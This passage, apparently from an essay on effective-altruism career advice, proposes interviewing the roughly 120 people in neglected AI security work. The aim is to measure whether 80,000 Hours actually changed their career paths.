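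Chaver counts about 120 people in the neglected parts of AI security, few enough to interview them all. An hour with each would take 120 hours, less time than 80,000 Hours spent on its old case studies. The interviewer could ask when they first considered the work, what else they had been planning, which other offers they had and whether they would have entered the field later anyway. The interviewer could then ask their employers about the second-choice candidate. The interviewer should be someone who doesn't work for 80,000 Hours, since people gave Cotra a different account when she asked.
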